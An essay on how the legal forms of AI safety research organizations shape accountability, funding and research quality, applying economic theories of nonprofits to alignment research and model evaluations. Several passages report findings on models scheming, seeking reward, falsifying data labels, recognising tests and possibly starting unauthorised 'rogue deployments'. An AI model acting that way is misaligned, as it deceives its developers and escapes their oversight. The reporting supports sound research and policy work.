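# Organizational form and accountability in AI safety research

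## What AI safety research organizations produce, and the forms they take

AI safety research is the study of how advanced AI systems could cause serious harm and how people might prevent it. One part, alignment research, is about making AI systems do what people intend. Researchers also measure what the systems can do, look for signs of dangerous behavior, and study whether a company could contain a system that misbehaved. Frontier AI companies (those that train the most capable models, such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI) do some of this work. Much of the rest comes from AI safety research organizations, whose main product is research or testing meant to reduce harm from advanced AI.

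Some AI safety research organizations are charities, at least one well-known group is now a company with investors, and some have no legal existence of their own. The legal form determines who may keep leftover money, who can dismiss the leaders and, to a large extent, where the income comes from. It is harder to tell whether the form also affects the quality of the research. Funders usually cannot judge safety research, and those who would benefit from it are not involved in the funding arrangement.

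### What they make

The research paper is the most familiar product. Apollo Research's *A Science of Scheming* collects the papers of a group, started in 2023, that studies scheming, in which an AI system covertly pursues goals its developers did not intend. One paper from July 2026 examines why visible misbehavior is falling in the newest models. The models could be becoming better aligned, or only getting better at whatever they believe a grader rewards. The researchers found that the reinforcement learning (training by reward) used on production models makes them seek reward more. Company teams write papers too, sometimes with outsiders. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) describes tests that OpenAI built with Apollo, along with a training method that reduced scheming without eliminating it.

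A test of one model is narrower and faster. A third-party evaluator, an outside organization that tests an AI company's models or safety practices, typically gets a near-final version before release, runs it through prepared situations and reports how often it misbehaved. Apollo Research lists eighteen such assessments between August 2024 and October 2026, covering models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. These assessments do not always end in a verdict, and in February 2026 Apollo declined to give any formal assessment of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6.

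Risk assessments can cover a whole company or several. For the *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR, a nonprofit, access to their most capable internal models and to non-public information about how their staff used and monitored AI. METR then assessed whether AI agents at these companies might try to start a "rogue deployment", in which they would operate without anyone knowing about it or allowing it, and whether they had the ability and the chance to do so. It concluded that the agents plausibly could have started small rogue deployments, but could not have made them highly robust against security and monitoring. METR also investigates incidents after they happen. Its recent work includes a brief investigation of how AI agents behaved in a hacking incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models.

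Some organizations also produce software. The AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* records that the UK government's testing body has published an open-source framework for running evaluations. The framework is called Inspect, and Apollo Research announced on *Our blog* in November 2024 that it was adopting it. People who install a tool like this find out fairly soon whether it runs, a check that readers of a test report or risk assessment don't have.

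### One report and three parties

In September 2026 Apollo Research reported on its tests of GPT-6 Astra, then a new OpenAI model. The tests broadly examined whether the model would deceive or sabotage the people it worked for. Apollo had a near-final version for three days and ran it in six environments designed to provoke misbehavior. On two of those days the testers could also read the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering. Astra falsified data labels in 0.17% of runs, compared with 36% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, but it also verbalized some awareness of being tested in 41–51% of samples. Given this and the short testing window, Apollo concluded that the low rates were "not substantial evidence" about Astra's alignment either way.

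According to Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025), Apollo generally asks the party it works for, in this case the developer, to pay a fair market price for a report of this kind, and it turns down fees that depend on the result. The users are whoever acts on the finding, such as an official weighing restrictions on the model or a hospital deciding whether to give it access to patient records. The intended beneficiaries are the people a deceptive model could harm, most of whom will never hear that a test took place.

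Different people pay for a deception test, use it and benefit from it, although the roles overlap a little because the developer's own staff also read the report. Someone who buys a kettle, by contrast, fills all three roles and knows within a day whether it works. The beneficiaries of a deception test have no say when the evaluator and developer agree on its scope and price.

It also takes a long time to learn whether the report was good. If Astra never deceives a user, the test may have been sound, or it may have been useless and the users lucky. If the model does deceive someone two years later, investigators would still have to work out whether the testers missed something they should have caught, or whether nobody could have caught it in three days. Apollo Research reported in a July 2025 research note that its tests for precursors of scheming had limited power to predict the results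 of its more direct tests. Comparing the tests with what models do in ordinary use would take longer, and for the worst outcomes the comparison would be possible only if those outcomes happened.

A September 2026 post on Apollo Research's blog argues that testing the final version of a model could not have caught problems like the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development.

### The forms

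A nonprofit may earn a surplus but may not pay it out to those who control it. Some economists see this ban, called the nondistribution constraint, as a reason to trust a seller whose work the buyer cannot check. Nonprofits may still charge for their work. Epoch AI, which studies trends in AI, lists grants alongside work for Google DeepMind, OpenAI and investment firms in *Funders*. It aims to charge at least as much as industry consultants and puts any profit back into its mission, mainly by subsidizing its public research. METR relies mostly on donations. Because nobody owns a nonprofit, it is hard to say whom its leaders answer to. McDonnell and Rozenshtein (2024), in *The Promise and Perils of Nontraditional Corporate AI Governance*, point out that nonprofit boards typically choose their own successors and have no shareholders who could vote them out or sue them.

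A project under a fiscal sponsor borrows a charity's legal existence. Some donors can give only to registered charities, and setting one up is slow and expensive for, say, a single researcher with a one-year grant. So an existing charity, the fiscal sponsor, receives the money and houses the project. Northeastern University School of Law's *Fiscal Sponsorships* (2025) describes two common versions under US law:

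- In the comprehensive version, lawyers' "Model A", the project's staff become the sponsor's employees, its assets belong to the sponsor, and the sponsor has the final say. The fee is generally 10–15% of donations.
- In the lighter version, "Model C", the project stays a separate body that manages its own affairs, and the sponsor passes donations on as grants. The fee is usually 4–9%.

Ashgro, which specializes in AI safety, provides comprehensive fiscal sponsorship. According to its *FAQs*, it hires the project's leader as an employee and typically keeps 5–10% of the project's revenue. The Nonprofit Law Blog's *Fiscally sponsored entities … Model A* explains that such a project has no separate legal existence, and that the sponsor can remove its leaders, subject to any contracts they hold. This is easy to miss because a sponsored project can look like any other institute from outside. The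 leaders have some protection, since they can end the agreement and choose a new sponsor if the old one approves the choice. The Center for AI Risk Management & Alignment (CARMA) is a project of a charity called Social & Environmental Entrepreneurs.

An ordinary company may pay its profit to shareholders, who also elect its board. McDonnell and Rozenshtein describe the norm in US corporate law, strongest in Delaware, that shareholder returns should take priority when safety and profit conflict, although courts give managers considerable discretion.

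The public benefit corporation (PBC) is also a for-profit company that has shareholders and may pay dividends, but its directors must balance shareholders' returns against a public benefit named in its charter. Apollo took this form in January 2026, when it left its fiscal sponsor. It announced outside investors and a product team, and reserved one of its three board seats for a "mission director", who is independent of the company and its funders and may put the mission ahead of other considerations (Apollo Research, 2026). Anthropic, also a PBC, went further by giving an independent trust the power to appoint some of its directors, as McDonnell and Rozenshtein explain.

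The term "public benefit corporation" can refer to either a nonprofit or a for-profit organization. CARMA's *Senior Technical Specialist, AI Risk Assessment*, a job advertisement, calls the center's sponsor a "nonprofit public benefit corporation", which is a kind of charity and cannot pay dividends. From here on, PBC always means the for-profit kind.

A university laboratory belongs to its university, which employs the researchers and receives the grants. Good Ventures' *UC Berkeley — Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence (2021)* (2021) records a five-year award of $11,955,246 to the University of California, Berkeley for the center (CHAI). Jobs below the level of professor can be short-term. In January 2026, UC Berkeley (2026) advertised a one-year research post at CHAI, extendable if performance was good and funding continued.

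Government institutes are one of two other kinds of body that do similar work and make useful comparisons. The AI Security Institute's *About* page describes it as a research organization at the heart of the UK government, within the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. That placement is out of date. The UK government's *Machinery of Government changes*, published in July 2026, records that the Prime Minister moved responsibility for the institute to the Cabinet Office, the department at the center of government, and broke up its former department. In September, the Cabinet Office announced the institute's vice-chair in *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). A government can move an institute like this between departments without asking any donor or shareholder.

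A safety team inside an AI company, like a comprehensively sponsored project, has no separate legal existence, but its host is a business. Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025) lists OpenAI as a privately held public benefit corporation with several safety teams, and puts safety staff at under 5% of the total at each of the five large companies it compares. Safety research is therefore not these companies' main product, so even a team that publishes good papers falls outside the definition of an AI safety research organization.

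Funding often crosses these boundaries. OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* announces $7.5 million for the Alignment Project, a fund for outside researchers that the AI Security Institute set up in July 2025. The fund has since reached £27 million.

| Form | Who may take a surplus | Who appoints the leaders | Usual income | Current example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nonprofit | No one | A board that usually picks its own successors | Donations and grants, some paid work | METR |
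| Project under a fiscal sponsor | No one | The sponsor's board has the last word (comprehensive version) | Donations and grants, less the sponsor's fee | CARMA |
| Ordinary company | Shareholders | A board that shareholders elect | Customers and investors | Google and Microsoft have this form, but safety research is not their main product |
| PBC | Shareholders | A board that shareholders elect, unless the company gives some seats to others | Customers and investors, sometimes grants | Apollo Research |
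| University laboratory | No one | The university | Grants | CHAI, at UC Berkeley |
| Government institute | No one | Ministers and officials | Public money | The UK's AI Security Institute |
| Team inside an AI company | The company's shareholders | The company's management | The company's own budget | The alignment team at OpenAI |

### Accountability, feedback and four tests

An outsider cannot tell from an organization's form whether its research is good. Accountability and feedback are also relevant to research quality, and people often confuse the two. Accountability means that someone can demand an answer and impose a consequence, while feedback is information that improves the work.

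The power to remove an organization's leaders and the expertise to criticize its research can exist separately. A fiscal sponsor's board can dismiss a project's leaders, and it has reason to watch them because, as Northeastern University School of Law notes, a sponsor that lets money go to non-charitable purposes can lose its own tax exemption. This makes the leaders accountable for spending, but a sponsor can check every receipt and still not know whether an experiment on deception was badly designed. Epoch AI, by contrast, prefers partners who can criticize its work usefully, and it worked with the Electric Power Research Institute to make its estimates of AI's energy demand more accurate. The institute could improve those estimates without having any power over who runs Epoch.

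METR's risk report of early 2026 incorporated company feedback but provided little accountability. METR sent the companies a draft a week before publication to notify them, not to seek their approval, and made minor edits for accuracy and completeness after they commented. But any company could have silently left the exercise before approving the use of its non-public information. METR therefore could not make a company answer for what the assessors found, and it wrote that the pilot "was not designed to provide robust accountability".

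Four tests help to tell whether an organization, whatever its form, gets feedback that counts:

1. Do competent people see the work? Mistakes survive when nobody able to spot them gets to look.
2. Can researchers report bad news without loss? If they cannot, good news from them means little, because readers would have heard it anyway.
3. Does the verdict on the work change funding or staffing? Otherwise weak research carries on just as strong research does.
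4. Do researchers choose topics for their importance, and not for what sells? A flawless answer to a minor question protects nobody.

Readers need more than a score to assess an evaluation. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *What information should AI evaluators share?* asks evaluators to explain what they measured, how they measured it and why the method suits the purpose, because readers otherwise cannot judge whether a metric measures what it is supposed to.

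METR was unusually frank about how it handles bad news. It admitted that its need for good working relationships with the companies had affected its judgment calls, and that in some cases it held back an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to its main assessment. Readers cannot tell which of these claims METR would have left out anyway, even though each omission sounds like ordinary editing on its own.

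The one-year post at UC Berkeley depends on a judgment of performance, as the test about funding and staffing requires. But it also depends on continued grant funding, so a researcher's departure is weak evidence about the quality of the research. Apollo Research gave growing market demand as one reason for becoming a PBC, and it keeps its product team separate from its research. That separation will hold only to the extent that researchers choose topics by their importance, even when no customer wants the answers.

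## Contract failure: why a ban on paying out profit might earn trust

People who pay for work they cannot check have to rely on the motives of whoever does it. The nondistribution constraint changes those motives, because the people who run a nonprofit cannot pocket what it saves by doing the work badly. Henry Hansmann, an American law professor, built a general theory of nonprofits on this idea in *The Role of Nonprofit Enterprise*, a 1980 article in the Yale Law Journal. *Reforming Nonprofit Corporation Law* (Hansmann, 1981) restated the theory more briefly and drew legal conclusions from it.

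### Hansmann's argument

Hansmann starts by treating donors as buyers. Someone who gives to the American Red Cross is trying to buy help for disaster victims, not giving its directors money to spend however they like. Similarly, someone who gives to the Metropolitan Opera is trying to buy more and better opera. Hansmann calls both donors and paying customers an organization's patrons. An ordinary company could offer to sell patrons the same things, so the theory has to explain why nonprofits usually provide them instead.

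Suppose a company promised to deliver 100 pounds of dried milk to hungry children in Africa for every $10 it received. The owners could send half the milk, or none, and keep the money they saved. The people paying never meet the children, so they would have no simple way of finding out. A contract is of little use to someone who cannot tell when the other side has broken it. Hansmann calls this contract failure. A nonprofit's managers may draw reasonable pay but may not take the surplus, so they have less to gain from sending less milk. People who understand this will prefer to pay the nonprofit, and Hansmann thinks that is why nonprofits provide almost all relief of this kind.

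Contract failure arises in three situations:

- A patron pays for a service to somebody else, as with the dried milk.
- The product is a public good, meaning that it costs little more to provide it to many people than to one, and that it is hard to stop anyone from enjoying it. Hansmann's examples are noncommercial broadcasting, public monuments and scientific research. Contributors cannot see whether their money led to more research or went into someone's pocket.
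- The service is complex and personal, like nursing care, day care or education. A nursing home patient may be too ill to judge the care, and has to leave a great deal to the home's discretion.

Hansmann also sorts nonprofits by where their money comes from. Donative nonprofits, such as the Red Cross, get most of their income from donations. Commercial nonprofits get most of theirs from charging for goods or services. They include many hospitals and nursing homes, as well as two organizations that do testing, Consumers Union (which publishes *Consumer Reports*) and the Educational Testing Service. Universities are a mixture of the two types. Hansmann meant the theory to cover donors and customers equally, and critics later attacked it mainly on this point.

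Grant-funded alignment research fits two of these situations. Donors pay to protect strangers, and the product is scientific research, which Hansmann names as a public good. Once a team publishes a method for detecting deception, every developer can use it, and a person who gave $1,000 cannot know whether the method would have existed without the donation.

Hansmann's theory applies less clearly to paid testing. As with other complex services, a developer that commissions a deception test leaves a lot to the tester's judgment. But unlike a frail patient, the developer employs engineers who could rerun the test. The officials and hospitals who rely on the result are the least able to judge the work, and they aren't the ones paying. In Hansmann's theory, patrons choose a nonprofit to protect themselves. A developer that would be content with a lenient report has no such reason to look for one,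 even if the public would be better off with a nonprofit tester.

### When a selfish founder would choose the nonprofit form

Hansmann gave no formal model, but the economists Edward Glaeser and Andrei Shleifer later supplied a simple one in *Not-for-profit entrepreneurs* (2001). They ask why a founder with no charitable feelings might give up the right to take profits. They also change the underlying problem slightly, since the buyer in their model may know that the product is shoddy but cannot prove it to a court.

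The founder first picks a legal form, then sells one unit and collects the price, and only then decides how good the product will be. Four things determine the outcome:

- The buyer pays z for a product of benchmark quality q*, which one can read as the quality promised. For every unit by which the buyer expects quality to fall short, the price drops by m.
- Delivering quality q costs the producer c(q) in money.
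- Falling short also costs the producer b(q* − q) in damaged reputation or a bad conscience.
- Whatever is left of the price after costs is surplus. A company's owner takes it as cash. The head of a nonprofit can enjoy it only as perquisites, such as better offices or longer vacations, and values each dollar of surplus at d, which is less than 1.

The producer chooses quality after receiving payment. For a company's owner, one more unit of quality costs c'(q) in cash and avoids b in shame or lost reputation, so the owner improves the product until c'(q) = b. The head of a nonprofit faces the same cost but could spend the savings from lower quality only on perquisites, and values each dollar of them at d, which is less than a dollar in cash. That person therefore stops where d × c'(q) = b, or c'(q) = b/d. Because d is below 1, b/d is greater than b, and because extra quality gets more expensive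 as quality rises, the nonprofit delivers more of it.

For example, if the cost is q²/2, the next unit of quality costs q. With b = 2, d = 0.5, z = 20 and a promised quality of 5, the company delivers quality of 2 and the nonprofit delivers 4. Both break the promise, but the nonprofit comes closer to keeping it. Whether the founder wants to run a nonprofit depends on m, which measures how much the buyer cares about hidden quality.

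| | Company, m = 4 | Nonprofit, m = 4 | Company, m = 1 | Nonprofit, m = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quality delivered | 2 | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| Price | 8 | 16 | 17 | 19 |
| Cost of production | 2 | 8 | 2 | 8 |
| Surplus | 6 | 8 | 15 | 11 |
| What the surplus is worth to the producer | 6 | 4 | 15 | 5.5 |
| Loss from falling short | 6 | 2 | 6 | 2 |
| Producer's payoff | 0 | 2 | 9 | 3.5 |

When m is 4, buyers dock the company so heavily for its expected shoddiness that even a wholly selfish founder does better with a nonprofit. When m is 1, they hardly care, and the founder would rather have the cash. The two forms pay equally at m = 3.2. (Glaeser and Shleifer's printed proposition has the two sides of this threshold the wrong way round, but their proof and their discussion both have the nonprofit winning when m is high.)

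Buyers in this model correctly predict what each kind of organization will deliver and pay accordingly, so the nonprofit form earns trust only from people who both understand it and care about what they can't verify. Because m measures the payer's concern, the people a deceptive AI model could harm might care enormously about the quality of a test without affecting its price, unless a donor or a government pays on their behalf.

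Higher profitability also favors the for-profit form. If the benchmark price rises from 20 to 30 while m stays at 4, the company's payoff becomes 10 and the nonprofit's 7, so the founder switches to a company. Glaeser and Shleifer show that this holds generally, and that a very profitable organization is unlikely to be a nonprofit. Apollo Research's move to a PBC fits the pattern, since Apollo gave growing market demand as one reason. But it also took on outside investors, and that might have been reason enough to move, because a nonprofit has no shares to sell them.

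If the producer doesn't mind falling short at all, b is zero and both forms deliver nothing. With d at 0.5, the ban on paying out profit doubles the effect of whatever conscience or reputation the producer already has, but it doesn't create either.

The arrangement also fails if the founder can collect money as a nonprofit, convert to a company and then take the profit. Glaeser and Shleifer thought that US restrictions on such conversions made nonprofit status a fairly credible promise, though they acknowledged that some abuses occur.

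### Gifts and reputations

The model needs a small change to account for donations, because each extra dollar of perquisites is presumably worth less to a nonprofit's head than the last. A donation pays for more perquisites, so it lowers the value of the next dollar's worth and gives the head even less reason to skimp on quality. In the example, if a donation lowers that value from 0.5 to 0.4, quality rises from 4 to 5. The same donation to a company leaves quality at 2, because it only gives the owner more cash. Donors therefore have a reason to prefer nonprofits even without a tax deduction.

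Other income also gives donors a reason to leave. Glaeser and Shleifer find that donations fall by a dollar for each dollar a nonprofit gains from other sources, because one more gift will not much change the behavior of an organization that is already financially comfortable. They cite City Year, an American national service program that struggled to find private donors, apparently because it already had substantial public money. If donors to AI safety think the same way, an evaluator that starts earning fees should expect its grants to shrink. Donors may have other motives, though, and some might see paying customers as a sign that the work is useful.

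Besides a ban on paying out profit, Glaeser and Shleifer list reputation, certification and competition as answers to hidden quality. Few buyers can judge a diamond, but diamond sellers are ordinary companies because the Gemological Institute of America can certify the stones. The institute is itself a nonprofit, and Glaeser and Shleifer presume this is partly to assure buyers that sellers would find it hard to corrupt. A third-party evaluator of AI models does a similar job under harder conditions. A gem certifier can examine the whole stone and knows what to look for, while an evaluator might have three days with a model that sometimes detects that it is being tested.

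Reputation works best when customers return and can judge the quality of their last purchase. Vlassopoulos (2009), in *Quality, Reputation and the Choice of Organizational Form*, extended Glaeser and Shleifer's model to repeated dealings and found that the for-profit form is preferable when producers can sustain a reputation. Choi (2014), in *Relational Sanctions against Non-Profit Organizations*, also starts from repeated dealings but reaches a conclusion more favorable to nonprofits. In Choi's theory, customers can discipline a nonprofit with shorter punishments than a company would need, which makes the nonprofit form attractive even to a founder who wants profit.

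For alignment research, the implications of these results depend on the product. A maker of evaluation software can build a reputation on whether the software works, so it has little need for nonprofit status. A reputation for good deception tests will depend on things people can see sooner, such as clear writing, famous coauthors or access to new models, which are only weak evidence of whether the tests would catch a deceptive model.

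### Donors, buyers and the kind of ignorance each has

Ira Ellman, a law professor who had helped draft California's nonprofit code, thought that Hansmann had treated two different problems as one. A donor to the aid charity CARE may know that it feeds people but not whether their own donation provided any extra meals. Ellman calls this a problem of marginal impact. Buyers don't have this problem, because they can see that they got what they paid for. Parents who pay a nursery, for example, can see that it has admitted their child. They may not know whether the care is any good, but Ellman (1982), in *Another Theory of Nonprofit Corporations*, argues that the ban on paying out profit doesn't solve that problem. The strict duties that come with nonprofit status concern money, so a manager who took an inflated salary would breach them, but one who chose a bad teaching method would not.

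Ellman also doubted that buyers are as helpless as Hansmann supposed. Jamie Newton of San Francisco State University had surveyed people who paid for child care in the city, and a substantial majority found it very or moderately easy to judge a program's quality. When they rated the importance of various attributes, nonprofit status came last.

In Ellman's view, the rules give even donors only partial help. They solve the donors' problem if donors don't mind which lawful use the charity picks, if they prefer every lawful use to the unlawful ones, and if somebody enforces the rules. A person who gives to a university for student aid may well mind, because the university can spend the gift on student aid and move its own money elsewhere. Still, Ellman borrows a point from the economist Estelle James that a company can keep a gift that has no visible effect on its output, whereas a nonprofit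 has to spend it on something, even if it isn't quite what the donor had in mind.

Ellman's criticism is more damaging for AI safety than for charity in general, because so much of the field's money comes from professional funders. Ellman notes that foundations and government agencies often write similar restrictions into their grants, so the nonprofit form adds little for them. A donor who pays for an entire program can also be fairly sure that it would not have happened otherwise. Good Ventures' award of nearly $12 million to Berkeley's CHAI is closer to that case than to a $20 gift to CARE. Large funders of alignment research therefore have little trouble confirming their marginal impact, but they do have trouble ensuring quality, which Ellman says the nonprofit form was never any good at protecting.

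Glaeser and Shleifer's model contains the best reply to Ellman, although they did not write it as one. The ban works in their model without anyone catching misconduct, whereas Ellman thinks of it as a set of rules for doing so. The nonprofit delivers 4 instead of 2 because its head benefits less from the money that skimping would save, and this works just as well when the payer is a customer. Newton's survey is also weaker evidence than it looks, because it measured how confident parents were, and Ellman concedes that they might be wrong. The reader of a deception test has even less to go on than parents, who see their child every evening.

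The grant contract is also an imperfect substitute. A foundation can bargain for restrictions on how an organization uses its money, but small donors won't bother, and a charity would find it impractical to follow different rules for every dollar. Ellman accepts this and defends a uniform label because it is convenient. Donors can rely on a label like "nonprofit" only if the law allows no exceptions, just as shoppers rely on the word "prime" on a package of beef.

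Ellman argues that control matters most for buyers, and that the ban on dividends is only one of the rules that secure it. Parents who want good care, for example, can form a nonprofit and run the nursery themselves. Whether this arrangement suits model testing depends on who the buyers are. AI companies commission many of the tests, so an evaluator controlled by its customers would be controlled by the companies it tests.

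### Cheating without taking any money

Glaeser and Shleifer's list of perquisites includes free meals and better offices, but also lower effort and shorter workdays, which are awkward for the theory. A research director who goes home early takes no money from the organization, so the ban on paying out profit doesn't apply. If the research suffers as a result, the perquisite itself has lowered quality.

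The worked example treated the whole cost of quality as money, which the head of the nonprofit discounts by half. If half of the cost is instead the producer's own effort, the discount applies only to the other half, because effort is just as tiring under either legal form. The company still delivers 2, but the nonprofit now delivers about 2.7 instead of 4. If the entire cost is effort, both deliver 2 and the ban has no effect.

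Alignment research costs money, mostly for salaries and computing. But the parts that outsiders find hardest to check, such as rereading transcripts by hand or looking for flaws in one's own result, require more patience than money. The ban therefore gives readers the least assurance about these parts, where they need it most.

The nonprofit form is also an unreliable signal of who runs an organization. Glaeser and Shleifer suggest that founders who care more about quality will usually lean towards nonprofits, so the choice could reveal good character. But the form also attracts people who like perquisites. A founder who values them almost as much as cash (d = 0.9) runs a nonprofit that delivers quality of only 2.2, barely better than the company. If buyers mistake it for the ordinary nonprofit in the table and pay 16, this founder's payoff is 6.6, while a founder who values perquisites less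 and delivers quality of 4 gets 2. Buyers may eventually notice and pay less, but that could take a long time in a field where quality takes years to show.

Some founders choose the nonprofit form for reasons unrelated to character or comfort. In *The Governance of Not-for-Profit Firms* (2002), Glaeser treats tax privileges as central to many nonprofits. A year earlier, he and Shleifer had played down taxes, pointing out that Americans founded nonprofits such as the Sierra Club long before the country had a modern income tax, and that most donors get no significant tax benefit. Both views can be true, but if an AI safety group becomes a charity because certain donors can give only to charities, that choice is very little evidence of how carefully it works.

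There is also some evidence against the signal. In a 2008 study, Anup Malani and Guy David looked at whether nonprofits mention their status in their advertising, and argued against the idea that the status signals quality (cited in Cathy Hwang and Dorothy Lund, *Purpose and Nonprofit Enterprise*, 2025). Comparing quality directly is harder. Glaeser and Shleifer note that if a buyer can't prove that quality is poor, an economist with data will probably struggle too, which might be why some comparisons of nonprofit and for-profit hospitals found no difference.

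Defenders of the nonprofit form can answer that shareholders would not fix any of this. An attentive shareholder would stop a manager from going home early, but would also object to an extra month of checks that no customer will notice, because hidden quality affects profit only after someone uncovers it. This reply seems right, and it leaves the nonprofit with an advantage wherever skimping saves money, but it doesn't show that nonprofit staff work hard. According to SIOE, a society for institutional and organizational economics, the trade-off in Glaeser and Shleifer's model is that a nonprofit has less reason to cut quality but also less reason to keep its costs down.

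Boards can help a little. Glaeser and Shleifer point out that nonprofits often fill their boards with donors or with people who have no use for the perquisites, and both have reason to object to waste. A donor on the board of an alignment group would notice an extravagant office, but might attend a year of presentations without noticing that the main experiment could not have failed.

### Purpose as an alternative explanation

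Hwang and Lund raise a different objection to Hansmann, that nonprofits do well even where buyers can easily judge quality. A foundation controls the brewer Carlsberg, though drinkers can tell whether they like a beer without a ban on dividends. Charitable bodies of various kinds also control Rolex, IKEA and the chocolate maker Hershey. In Denmark, roughly 1,400 foundations that own businesses account for 5–10% of economic activity. Even in Hansmann's stronger cases, buyers have gained better information, such as college rankings, and nonprofit colleges have thrived anyway.

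Economists usually expect managers to serve themselves unless shareholders watch them, and a nonprofit has no shareholders. Hwang and Lund argue that a purpose people believe in can do some of the shareholders' job. It helps managers decide what to do, motivates employees, and gives employees, donors and customers a standard to hold the organization to. Giving up profit makes the purpose believable. Having no shareholders also removes a powerful group that might later push the organization in another direction.

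Hwang and Lund open with Anthropic, whose founders had left OpenAI over concerns about AI safety. They count it as a "nonprofit enterprise" because a trust helps choose its directors, though by the usual definition it isn't one, since it is a public benefit corporation (PBC). The example shows how far the theory reaches, because if purpose is what matters, a company that protects its purpose well enough might not need the nondistribution constraint at all.

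In Glaeser and Shleifer's model, a strong purpose can be represented by a high b, which measures how much an owner minds falling short. If a company's owner minds twice as much, so that b is 4, the company delivers quality of 4, the same as the nonprofit in the table. However, buyers can look up an organization's legal form but have to guess whether its purpose is sincere.

Hansmann's defenders can also argue that the Carlsberg case proves less than it seems to. Contract failure explains why patrons might prefer nonprofits where quality is hidden, which is consistent with nonprofits doing well elsewhere for other reasons. More importantly, Hwang and Lund mostly explain why these organizations last. They mention higher quality as one possible form of success, but say it is hard to quantify and offer anecdotal evidence. Drinkers would soon complain if a brewery with a noble purpose made bad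 beer, but an alignment group with a noble purpose might run bad experiments without anyone complaining.

A purpose can even make bad research harder to correct. In the model, b is the discomfort of knowingly delivering less than promised. Researchers who sincerely believe in a flawed method feel no such discomfort, so a larger b does not help. The more they care about the mission, the harder it may be to persuade them that two years of work were a mistake. Employees who understand the experiments are probably the best enforcers available under Hwang and Lund's theory, since they can see problems that donors cannot, but they also share the organization's assumptions.

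### Interesting questions and important ones

The arguments so far concern how well an organization does a given piece of work. A research organization also has to decide what to work on, and the ban has much less effect on that choice. Glaeser and Shleifer say their result depends on three conditions: cheating has to hurt the buyer, it has to bring in or save money, and it has to carry some cost that isn't financial. Choosing an elegant minor question over a tedious urgent one may well hurt the people the research is supposed to protect, but it saves no money, because the salaries and computing bills are about the same. The head of a nonprofit and the owner of a company therefore have equally little financial reason to avoid the urgent question.

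The ban does weaken the incentive to study topics that sell, since nobody at a nonprofit can personally collect the profit from a popular product. But the staff's own interests often guide the choice of topics instead. Glaeser argues that nonprofits, whose boards rarely answer to anyone outside, often come to resemble workers' cooperatives, which employees run largely for themselves. In a laboratory, the most attractive perk is probably the freedom to work on what one finds interesting. Glaeser and Shleifer similarly count research among the perks on which a nonprofit hospital may spend its surplus to please its doctors.

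Hansmann objected to hospitals that charge some patients more to subsidize work that appeals to doctors, such as research or the treatment of exotic cases. Ellman replied that research and the training of doctors are legitimate charitable purposes, and that courts applying traditional charity law do not ask how managers divide money between such purposes. Under Ellman's reading, an alignment group that spends five years on a question its founders love has broken no rule if the question falls within its stated mission. A better rule would be hard to write, because a study of a tiny artificial network could be the groundwork for a method that later detects a dangerous model, or it could be a puzzle that the researchers enjoy, and they may well not know which.

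Glaeser thinks the main check on this tendency is the need to compete in outside markets. A nonprofit hospital that puts its doctors' interests ahead of its patients will lose patients to other hospitals. A nonprofit alignment group competes mainly for grants, so the check depends on how well grantmakers judge which questions matter. Many grantmakers rely on advice from the same researchers who are applying.

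## What the law demands of each form, and who can enforce it

Every legal form has duties that somebody can enforce, so courts and regulators could in principle catch bad research that grantmakers miss. Whether they do depends on what each duty covers, who can sue over it, what the organization has to publish, and what happens to people who break the rules.

### Nonprofits

Most US nonprofits that do AI safety research are charities under section 501(c)(3) of the federal tax code, which sets two rules about private gain. The first, the nondistribution constraint, bars a charity from distributing profits to insiders such as directors and senior staff. The second requires the charity to serve the public, so any benefit to a private party, including an outsider, must be incidental. An evaluator that spent most of its donations on testing one AI company's products at a discount could break the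 second rule even if no director benefited.

If a charity pays its research director $600,000 when comparable jobs pay $400,000, the director owes a tax of 25% on the $200,000 excess, or $50,000, under section 4958 of the tax code, and must repay the excess. A director who doesn't repay it in time owes another 200%, or $400,000. In serious cases the IRS can also revoke the charity's tax exemption.

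State attorneys general supervise charities on the public's behalf. They can sue to recover misspent money, remove directors or close a charity, and they can object when a charity wants to hand its main assets to a business. A charity's own directors can often sue too. Donors usually cannot, unless they reserved that right when they made the gift, and the people the charity is supposed to help usually cannot either.

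The public's main source of information is Form 990, an annual tax return that charities must show to anyone who asks. It lists income, spending and the pay of directors and top earners, and includes the charity's own short account of what its three largest programs achieved. The public copy usually leaves out donors' names, so a reader might learn that an evaluator spent $4 million on testing, but not which AI company donated half of it. A project under comprehensive fiscal sponsorship files no return of its own, and its spending appears only as part of the sponsor's totals.

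### The Delaware public benefit corporation

The Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* subchapter requires directors to weigh profit, the company's named public benefit, and the best interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct. For a company that tests AI models for deception, those people would presumably include anyone a deceptive model could harm.

This is of limited use to them, though. Under the same section, directors owe no duty to anyone on account of that person's interest in the public benefit. Directors also satisfy their duty to balance if a decision is informed, free of conflicts of interest and "not such that no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve".

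Almost any decision passes that standard. Suppose a testing company's board reads a memo about an extra month of checks, which would cost $300,000 and make the testers less likely to miss something dangerous. The client wants the report in June, so the board votes to skip the checks. The directors were informed, owning shares in the company would not by itself give them a conflict of interest, and some sensible person would surely have made the same choice.

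If directors with no conflict of interest get the balance wrong, the statute does not treat the failure as disloyalty or bad faith unless the charter says so. Delaware companies commonly protect their directors from damages for most other failures, so a plaintiff who wins might get a court order but probably no money.

Only shareholders who together hold at least 2% of the company's shares can sue over the balance. For a company listed on a national stock exchange, $2 million worth of shares is enough if that is less than 2%. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters story from October 2026, gives Anthropic an expected valuation of $1.5 trillion, of which 2% would be $30 billion, so its listing in November gave many more people the right to bring such a case. A thirty-person PBC has no listed shares, and probably only its founders, its investors and perhaps a few early employees could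 sue it.

At least every two years, a PBC also has to give its shareholders a statement about its public benefit. The statement covers the board's objectives, the standards the board chose for measuring progress, facts based on those standards, and an assessment of the company's success. The company doesn't have to publish the statement or have an outsider check it unless its charter or bylaws require it.

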